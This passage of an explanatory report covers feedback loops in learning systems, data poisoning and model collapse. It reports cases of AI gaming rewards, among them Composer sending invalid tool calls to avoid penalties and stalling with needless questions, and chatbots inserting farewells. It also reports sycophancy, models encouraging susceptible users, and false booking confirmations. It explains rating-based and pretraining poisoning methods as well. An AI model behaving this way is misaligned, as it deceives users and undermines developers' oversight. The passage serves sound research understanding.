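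The same arithmetic applies to poisoned labels. Suppose the program copies the proportions in its training data perfectly, so δ is zero, and an attacker corrupts 10 of the 100 human labels in every round, or 1% of the new data. The program learns the error and repeats it in its own 900 labels. Over many rounds, the error in the whole dataset approaches 10%, ten times what an operator would estimate by counting only the attacker's labels.

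A more accurate program can be less well calibrated, meaning that its outputs match the true proportions in the data less closely. For example, two thirds of a set of photographs might show nurses and the rest doctors, with no way to tell them apart. A program that labels every photo "nurse" is right 67% of the time, but it removes doctors from the data it produces. A program that labels a random two thirds "nurse" and the rest "doctor" preserves the proportions but is right only 56% of the time. Users generally want the more accurate program, even though it distorts future training data more.

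In the first of three experiments, Taori and Hashimoto had a program classify small images, half of them dogs. It started with 50,000 images and received 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds. The share of images it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the program supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy improved in both cases because it had more data, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the shift.

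The second experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first version of the program labelled 90% of the people female, an error of 20 percentage points. When the program supplies 80% of the labels, the bound allows an error five times as large, or 100 points, so every possible result falls within it. After 16 rounds with that share, the program labelled 97% of the people female, compared with 95% when it supplied only half of the labels. In activities where men were the majority, the bias towards labelling people male grew.

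In the third experiment, a small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences and learned from its own completions. When the model sampled words roughly in proportion to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had calculated that limit from the first model's calibration error, δ, which can be smaller than the worst-case error the theorem requires. A bound based on a single measurement of δ is therefore a useful guide but not a safety guarantee.

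Training the model five times as long, until it nearly memorized its training data, stabilized beam search, and the number of quotation marks ended at 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) rose from 32 to 599, which would be a very poor trade-off for most users.

### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated data can also make a model first lose information about rare events and later produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

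Limited sample size alone can cause a feedback loop to amplify errors. Suppose a fault occurs on one crossing in 1,000, and a model generates 1,000 artificial crossings to train its successor. Even if the model has the probability exactly right, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them includes the fault. The successor will then have no record of the fault, and neither will later generations if each learns only from the one before. Shumailov and colleagues prove that repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to fixed-size samples from the previous fit eventually reduces the variance to zero, while the fitted distribution's expected distance from the original grows without limit. Imperfect training methods and models too simple to represent the data can add further errors.

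Another experiment in the same study used OPT-125m, a small language model, trained further on encyclopedia text. Each generation learned from text the previous one had produced. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 (lower is better). With no original text after the first generation, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When 10% of the original text was kept, performance declined only slightly.

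This experiment replaced most or all of the old data in each round. In practice, operators often keep old data and add new data to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by training small language models on children's stories. The models got worse when the stories generated by each model replaced the previous training set, but their error on test stories stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones and all those generated since. The larger training set did not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

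The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, the random error of every round adds to the last, and the nth model has n times the squared error of the first. If the data accumulate, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the total. Its effect on the model shrinks by a factor of i, and its contribution to the squared error by i². The total is

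1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With larger and larger sets of purely artificial data, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i², and the sum slowly grows without limit.

| Model | Data replaced | Growing set, all artificial | All data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

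Accumulation limits the damage, but in this calculation training on the artificial data never produces a better model than the first. Accumulation also helps less with errors that are always in the same direction. Random errors in different rounds partly cancel, which keeps the sum small, but a model that overestimates every delay by 1% will do so again in the next round. With no fresh data and batches of equal size, the more exact form of Taori and Hashimoto's bound allows such an error to grow to about 5% after 100 rounds, and to keep growing, even though the original data are kept. Most poisoning causes errors of this kind, because an attacker usually wants to move the advice in a particular direction.

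Results beyond language models were less uniform. In a model that generates faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. They also cite earlier work by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even with accumulated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled outputs with some randomness in all their experiments, and language models got worse faster when the sampling favored likely words more strongly. Shumailov and colleagues had used beam search, which probably worsened the deterioration. An advisory system that always gives its single best answer is closer to beam search than to random sampling.

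Later research has made the disagreement look smaller. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the limit for accumulated data beyond linear regression. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when artificial data fully replace normally distributed real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. Yet *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% artificial data can stop a model from improving.

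These claims can all be true because "collapse" has several meanings. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that keeps growing, while the 0.1% result concerns a model that stops improving with more data. That model's error may be stable but higher than necessary. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which considers models that learn from each other's output, notes that the definition still varies.

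Operators probably most need to know how much independent data each round requires. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that training on a mix of real and artificial data is safe only while the artificial share stays below a limit that depends on the task. They recommend watching for less varied output and declining performance on rare cases. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic decline, in which the real share falls from 100% to 15% over six stages, and counts the rounds before performance drops below a chosen level.

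Fresh data can include artificial questions if their answers are verified. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong separate labeler supplies verified answers to such questions before training. Each new model starts from the same base model and learns from all the verified data so far. The answers can then correct the model's mistakes, provided the labeler does not make the same ones.

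### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a system that learns only from accurate, up-to-date measurements can go wrong if its advice changes what it measures. Suppose the navigation service publishes a forecast that the delay on the bridge will be θ minutes. More drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is higher, so the actual delay is 6 − 0.5θ minutes. Each hour, the service uses the latest actual delay as its next forecast.

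A forecast of 4 minutes produces a delay of 4 minutes, so it stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. If false reports push the forecast up to 10 minutes, the next actual delays are 1, 5.5, 3.25 and about 4.4 minutes. The error changes direction and halves each time, so the forecast returns to 4 even if nobody removes the false reports.

If drivers react more strongly, the error grows instead. Suppose a forecast of θ produces an actual delay of 10 − 1.5θ. The stable forecast is again 4, but if each delay becomes the next forecast, a forecast of 5 leads to delays of 2.5, then 6.25, then about 0.6. Retraining more often would only make these swings faster.

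Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition under which retraining converges:

ε < γ / β

Here, ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. γ measures how strongly the loss function, which scores the model's errors, curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the function's slope can change. For a forecast that minimizes squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Its value is 0.5 in the first example and 1.5 in the second. The paper also shows that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions does not hold.

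The 10-minute threshold at the bridge violates the condition, because forecasts of 9.9 and 10.1 minutes send sixty vans to different roads. Suppose the vans cause much of the congestion, so the delay is 12 minutes when they cross and 4 when they do not, and a roadside sensor measures it in either case. The service will keep diverting the vans after a long delay and bringing them back after a short one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar example in which the best prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Diverting only part of the fleet would help, because a small change in the forecast would then have a smaller effect on traffic.

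Self-fulfilling predictions amplify errors in one direction. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk. If bad data add 1 point to the prediction in every round, the total error grows toward 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 points. In general, if each extra point of predicted risk adds ε points of actual risk, the error is multiplied by 1/(1 − ε). This matches the factor in Taori and Hashimoto's bound if ε is k/(m + k), the share of new examples labelled by the program.

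A stable prediction is not necessarily the best one, since a system that accounted for its own influence might do better. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal predictions are close when the influence is weak and the loss function is well behaved. But an operator cannot conclude that advice is good just because retraining has stopped changing it.

In hospitals, acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign would die without extra care. A model flags them, doctors treat them, and only 20 die. The death rate in the records is now 20%. If the hospital flags only patients whose risk is above 30%, a model retrained on these records will stop flagging such patients. As Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains, using a model to adjust care can change the assumptions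 on which the model was trained.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated a feedback loop in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often doctors followed the model's advice and how well the treatment worked. In each test, they set the model to catch 90% of patients who had the predicted outcome and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, so it would have raised more false alarms.

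One model could also make another less accurate. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital created it after a kidney-injury model had influenced care. When doctors used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In all three scenarios, models trained on the later data did worse than the original, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

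These figures come from simulated treatment decisions, and real hospitals seldom know in advance how closely doctors will follow a model or how much good it will do. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was used, so that a later model could distinguish patients who were never in much danger from those who survived because someone acted on a warning.

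### Reopening the bridge

At the bridge, the eight false reports of 60 minutes raised the average of 68 reports to 10.6 minutes. Suppose the service keeps a running average of all reports from that hour onwards. Because it diverts every van, it receives no further reports and the average stays at 10.6 minutes. The service will keep diverting vans after the attacker leaves, even though the true delay is still 4 minutes.

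Errors that make a route look better than it is usually correct themselves. If false reports made a slow bridge look fast, the service would send vans across, and their reports would soon raise the average crossing time again. Selective observation therefore makes unjustified warnings more persistent than unjustified recommendations, so one brief attack may be enough to keep vans off a road.

The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes acting against the current advice in order to learn whether it is right. Suppose the service sends 1 van in 20 across the bridge anyway, chosen at random. This gives three true reports of 4 minutes an hour. After h hours the running average is

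(720 + 12h) / (68 + 3h)

After the first hour it is 10.3 minutes, and after the second it is 10.05. In the third hour it falls below 10, and the service reopens the bridge. If one van in four were exploring, the service would reopen the bridge within the first hour.

Exploration wastes time when the warning is correct. If the detour adds 10 minutes and the bridge really has a 30-minute delay, each exploring van loses 20 minutes. Three vans an hour lose a total of one hour of driving time, and fifteen lose five. Hospitals can rarely accept the equivalent, which is withholding treatment from patients they believe are in danger. A delivery company can probably accept a few late parcels, and it can explore with vans carrying less urgent loads, as long as these vans would face the same delay as the others.

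The service could also recover faster by discarding old reports sooner. If it averaged only the last hour's reports, those from three exploring vans would be enough to reopen the bridge after an hour. But one new false report of 60 minutes among their three true ones would raise the average to 18 minutes and close the bridge again.

Exploration works much less well against an attacker who keeps sending false reports. With the running average, each true report of 4 minutes is 6 minutes below the threshold, so three an hour offset 18 minutes of excess delay. Each false report of 60 minutes adds 50 minutes of excess. The attacker needed eight false reports to close the bridge, but can keep it closed with one every two hours. With fifteen exploring vans an hour, the attacker would need nearly two false reports an hour.

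## Learning from users' ratings and reactions

Honest reports from vans can correct the average at the bridge because every crossing takes a definite time. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT often has nothing comparable to learn from, since no sensor records whether an explanation was clear or advice was sensible. Its developer can pay people to judge answers, but users provide many more judgements for free. Users report whether they liked an answer, which is usually related to its quality, but they can like a bad answer or dislike a good one, with or without an attacker.

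### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then to imitate example answers (fine-tuning). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

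To score new answers that no user has seen, the software has to predict how users would react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a system to do this for Meta's chatbot. Users could attach a heart to a reply, and did so about once in 1,000 messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a separate reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to receive one. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring one.

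A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users never react. Users also rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request, so the reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this helped little, so they relied on a separate safety score instead.

Some methods skip the reward model and train on the ratings directly. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which somebody preferred. Both compare the model with a frozen copy of its earlier version:

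r = log (new probability of the answer / old probability)

An answer whose probability rises from 10% to 20% has an r of about 0.69. KTO raises r for answers that users liked and lowers it for answers they disliked. DPO widens the gap in r between the preferred answer and the other one.

Developers can also use what people do after they receive an answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards. Among other things, the company measures whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the next message expresses dissatisfaction. These signals are far more plentiful than hearts because nobody has to press a button. They are also harder to interpret, since programmers may delete a good edit because their plans changed.

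### Poisoning a model with ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes the text, so the attacker can only reward what the model already says. The attacker can still teach the model something new by using prompts that make it produce either a true statement or a false one, more or less at random, then giving the false statement a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. These ratings look like normal feedback.

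The attack works best when both statements are about equally likely. Suppose the model gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can only upvote it when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. In a simplified model with just two possible answers, each upvote has an effect proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that the model nearly always gives has little room to become more likely. The expected effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to

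p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so a balanced prompt is roughly 25 times as effective as one that rarely produces the falsehood. Downvoting the true statement doubles the effect without changing the best value of p. Balanced prompts were easy to write. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gave it 47% of the time.

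For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, and simulated the ratings instead of collecting them from a live service. In one test, 200 of 2,000 rated answers came from the attacker and concerned an invented animal. The rest came from a public dataset that stood in for other users' feedback. After training with KTO, the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 51% of the time, up from 5%. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question that the attacker wanted to influence. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who relied on that test would not have noticed the attack.

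Guessing between two options gives 50%. At 51%, the model had lost its tendency to choose the truth and chose the two options about equally often. At 65%, it had a mild tendency to choose the falsehood. False financial news had a stronger effect. After training on 2,000 items, 200 of them poisoned, the model chose the false headline about 81% of the time. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoned items.

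If ordinary users of a chatbot react to one message in 1,000, an attacker who submits only 100 ratings supplies as many as those users do over 100,000 messages. A provider could make the attack harder by limiting how much any one account contributes to training.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animals and the false news, it had no effect in any test with up to 5,000 training items, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers repeated the false claims. Insecure code was an exception, because after training on 2,000 items, 200 of them poisoned, the model left out an important security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it new claims.

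For comparison, the researchers in the same study put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. KTO can therefore teach a false fact quite thoroughly, but an attacker who doesn't control the text is less effective because what the model learns from contrived prompts does not transfer well to ordinary ones.

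The training method matters too. With DPO and the same data, the corresponding figures were only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51% and 65%. The DPO results do show that the attack is not entirely specific to one method. The team used 7-billion-parameter models and a small set of topics, and could not test the safeguards of a commercial service. The study shows that ratings alone can change what a model prefers, but not that a single user could make a leading assistant spread false information.

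### Why the number can matter more than the share

Hillel and colleagues hypothesize why 100 poisoned items among 10,000 had such a large effect despite the clean data around them. The poisoned items, they suggest, all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern something else and neither support nor oppose the false claim.

Likewise, if the other 940 vans sent reports from other roads, the eight false reports at the bridge would fall from 12% to 0.8% of all reports, but the bridge average would stay at 10.6 minutes.

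In a neural network the separation is less complete, because every example can affect the same parameters. Suppose each poisoned item moves the model by g towards the false claim, and an average clean item moves it back by c. If the effects simply add up, the net movement after one pass through the data is

(poisoned items × g) − (clean items × c)

When c is zero, the number of clean items makes no difference. With 100 poisoned and 10,000 clean items, the false claim becomes more likely as long as c is less than a hundredth of g. General-purpose feedback probably meets this condition easily when the claim is obscure. c should be larger, and the attack harder, on subjects that many honest users ask about and rate, but the experiment did not test this.

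In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in pretraining, on a much larger scale. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%.

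Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Clean text hardly ever contains a rare trigger phrase, so c is close to zero. They add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

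A theoretical study, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), looks for the mechanism in a network simple enough to solve exactly. As the poisoned share of the data falls, the attacker needs a stronger, more conspicuous trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong for a model with fixed internal features, but only 10 times as strong for a model that can learn new features, because that model develops a detector for the trigger. This result makes it more plausible that attackers need only a near-constant number of poisoned examples, but does not prove it for large language models.

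Later experiments support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the specific figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in how a 4-billion-parameter model calls software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The clean data ranged from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which covered a hundredfold range. Clean examples also helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

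A backdoor from pretraining must also survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a more complex backdoor through all the later stages of training a 4-billion-parameter model. With 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training. Each share was tested in only one training run, but the result suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents may not be enough to produce a complicated behaviour in a finished assistant.

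Slanted opinions may fade in the same way. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned public discussions taught models to prefer one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, a poisoned share of 0.1% raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. Poisoned ratings, by contrast, enter during one of the last stages of training, so less clean training follows to weaken their effect.

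The share still matters when the aim is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed

Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, ten times as much clean text would reduce the damage about tenfold. Clean text is relevant here because it teaches the very skill that the poison disrupts. An operator who quotes a single safe percentage is therefore probably overestimating the protection against targeted attacks.

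### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can distort an assistant even when every user is sincere. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

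OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

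Some hypothetical numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

0.4w > 0.2(1 − w)

or when w is above one third. Let w start at 0.2, and suppose that two separate changes each add 0.1. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but both together bring w to 0.4 and reverse the result. A developer who tests the changes one at a time will not see this.

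OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

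The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used in training. A model that has learned to please users should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. The test could therefore show that the new signal was working without showing that it was a good signal to train on.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and planned to give more to long-term satisfaction. It also decided that faults in a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results were good.

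All of this comes from the company's account, written within days of the event. The account includes no measurements of how sycophantic the model became or how much the ratings contributed, and the company says only that the ratings likely played a role.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues published the kind of figures that are missing from the GPT-4o case. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight of predicted hearts in the total reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

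| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 100 in 100,000 messages received a heart to begin with, so a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000. The 16% fall in the helpfulness score, which came from a reward model based on expert judgements, applied to the replies as a whole. This trade-off can look attractive only if hearts are informative about the many users who never send one. There is some evidence that they are, because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But this is a correlation, and contented users may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay active.

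The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score in ways its designers did not intend. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

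However, farewells explain only a small part of the gain. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the 28% gain must have had another cause, and Han and colleagues think it was mainly a more cheerful tone. A change of tone is harder to classify than a misplaced goodbye, because some users may have appreciated it while others may have received encouragement when they needed a correction.

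Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. The model also correctly predicted that the new versions would receive more hearts. But the connection between hearts and helpful answers weakened during training, which no test of these predictions could have revealed.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor's five-hour release cycle leaves little time for a slow review like OpenAI's, although each version of Composer must pass automated tests before release. According to Jackson and colleagues, the short cycle has a technical advantage because the data come from the model being trained or a nearly identical one. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

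A/B tests showed modest gains. Edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The company tested its own product and gives no margins of error. Still, an edit that stays in the code is probably better evidence of quality than a heart reaction, because a programmer who keeps it usually has to deal with any problems it causes.

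Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. It reads files and runs commands by sending requests, known as tool calls, to other programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to send invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, since it would then never receive a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure scores −1. If Composer would succeed at a task 20% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. A broken request scores zero because the example disappears from the data, so breaking the request scores better on average whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures. In this example they would then score −1, which is worse than the average score of any attempt with some chance of success.

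The mistake resembles selective observation, except that the gap in the data came from a cleaning rule that looked reasonable. Dropping malformed records is safe only if the system that produces them cannot learn to produce more of them.

In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by replying with needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are often useful, which made this harder to recognize as cheating than a broken request. Nothing in the reward would eventually have discouraged further questions, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

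Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in a live product, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to scoring. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with there. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and will object, which in effect turns each attempt into a bug report.

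Real users supply information that a simulation lacks, but the argument depends on a condition they state themselves, that the reward captures what users want. In both of their examples it did not. Users may well have been annoyed by broken requests, but the cleaning rule removed the evidence before training. In the example with the questions, engineers who were watching the rate of edits exposed the problem.

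The argument is also stronger for code than for conversation. A programmer finds out fairly soon if a program doesn't run, whereas the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model. But a user may keep an edit for months without realizing that it omits a security check, and all that time the edit will count as a success in the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as assistants take on longer tasks, since users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

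The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar case for a video recommender. It describes reward models as open to reward hacking and argues that using users' own behaviour reduces this risk because it reflects their real preferences. In one live comparison, training on user behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. However, the behaviour signals took account of how long people watched, so watch time would be expected to rise even if viewers valued the videos no more than before.

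### Users who are easier to influence

An average over all users can also hide harm to a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models with KTO on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the simulated users described a problem such as a temptation to use drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

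Training on users' ratings favors a model that adapts to each user. If 98% of users reward sound advice and 2% reward encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98% of them, one that encourages everyone pleases 2%, and one that adapts to each user pleases all of them. Adapting raises the average by only 2 percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, so it looks like a small improvement to an operator who watches the average.

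The result is much like a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by a type of person instead of a phrase. Standard tests are therefore likely to miss it. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language and found no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

Their attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, which could give an operator false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but not reliably. In a booking task where the reservation system always failed, the model trained without this filter learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The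 filter detected false statements more easily than discouraging remarks, such as one about the weather at the destination.

These experiments show what the reward encourages but don't measure how often it happens in practice. Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. They reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real people reward bad advice, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

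The later test of Meta's chatbot on real users provides suggestive evidence. Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be especially open to influence. But they broke the results down by type of conversation, not by type of user, so the averages would hardly have shown it if the chatbot had learned to treat a susceptible 2% of users differently.

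## Poisoned experience in memories shared by AI agents

An AI agent with a memory can change its behaviour after a single task, because it reads notes on earlier work before starting the next one, whereas ratings change an assistant only after its developer trains the model on them. If many agents share the notes, one bad note can mislead all of them, and there is no training run in which a developer might catch it.

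### Learning without retraining

Such an agent learns without any change to the weights of its language model. After a task, the system stores a record of what the agent did and how it turned out. When a similar task comes up, the system retrieves the closest records and adds them to the model's instructions. In some systems, a model also turns several records into a general rule or a skill, which is a written procedure that other agents can reuse.

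Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, describe a system that also learns which records are worth retrieving. Each record has a score, Q. The system first finds records of similar tasks and then ranks them by a mixture of similarity and Q. After the new task, it updates the score of every record it used:

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

Here r is the reward for the new task, and α, set to 0.3 in the experiments, determines how fast the score moves. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, a record that starts at 0 rises to 0.3 after one successful task, 0.51 after two and 0.83 after five.

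This kind of learning raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on operating-system tasks it had not seen before from 67.3% without the memory to 74.6% with it. One model can also use another's memory. Qwen3-235B scored 15% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and 53.1% with a memory that Gemini 3 Pro had built up on the same benchmark. Much of that gain probably came from copied answers, since *MemRL* attributes Gemini's own improvement there to memorizing solutions. The result still shows that a model can rely heavily on notes that another model wrote, and it would presumably rely on wrong ones too.

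A record's score depends on the check that decides whether a task succeeded. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the check passes failed tasks, a bad record can quickly earn a high score and spread its error. Scores can mislead even when the check is accurate, because a record gets credit for every successful task it was retrieved for, including those the agent would have completed anyway. In one of their examples, the model reviewed a failed task and wrote a record concluding that its commands had worked, which does not explain the failure. Agents still succeeded in 55 of the 59 tasks for which the system retrieved this record. Such records may contain useful advice, but about two thirds of these tasks succeed without any memory, so a high score is weak evidence that a record is right.

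### Writing and retrieving a false record

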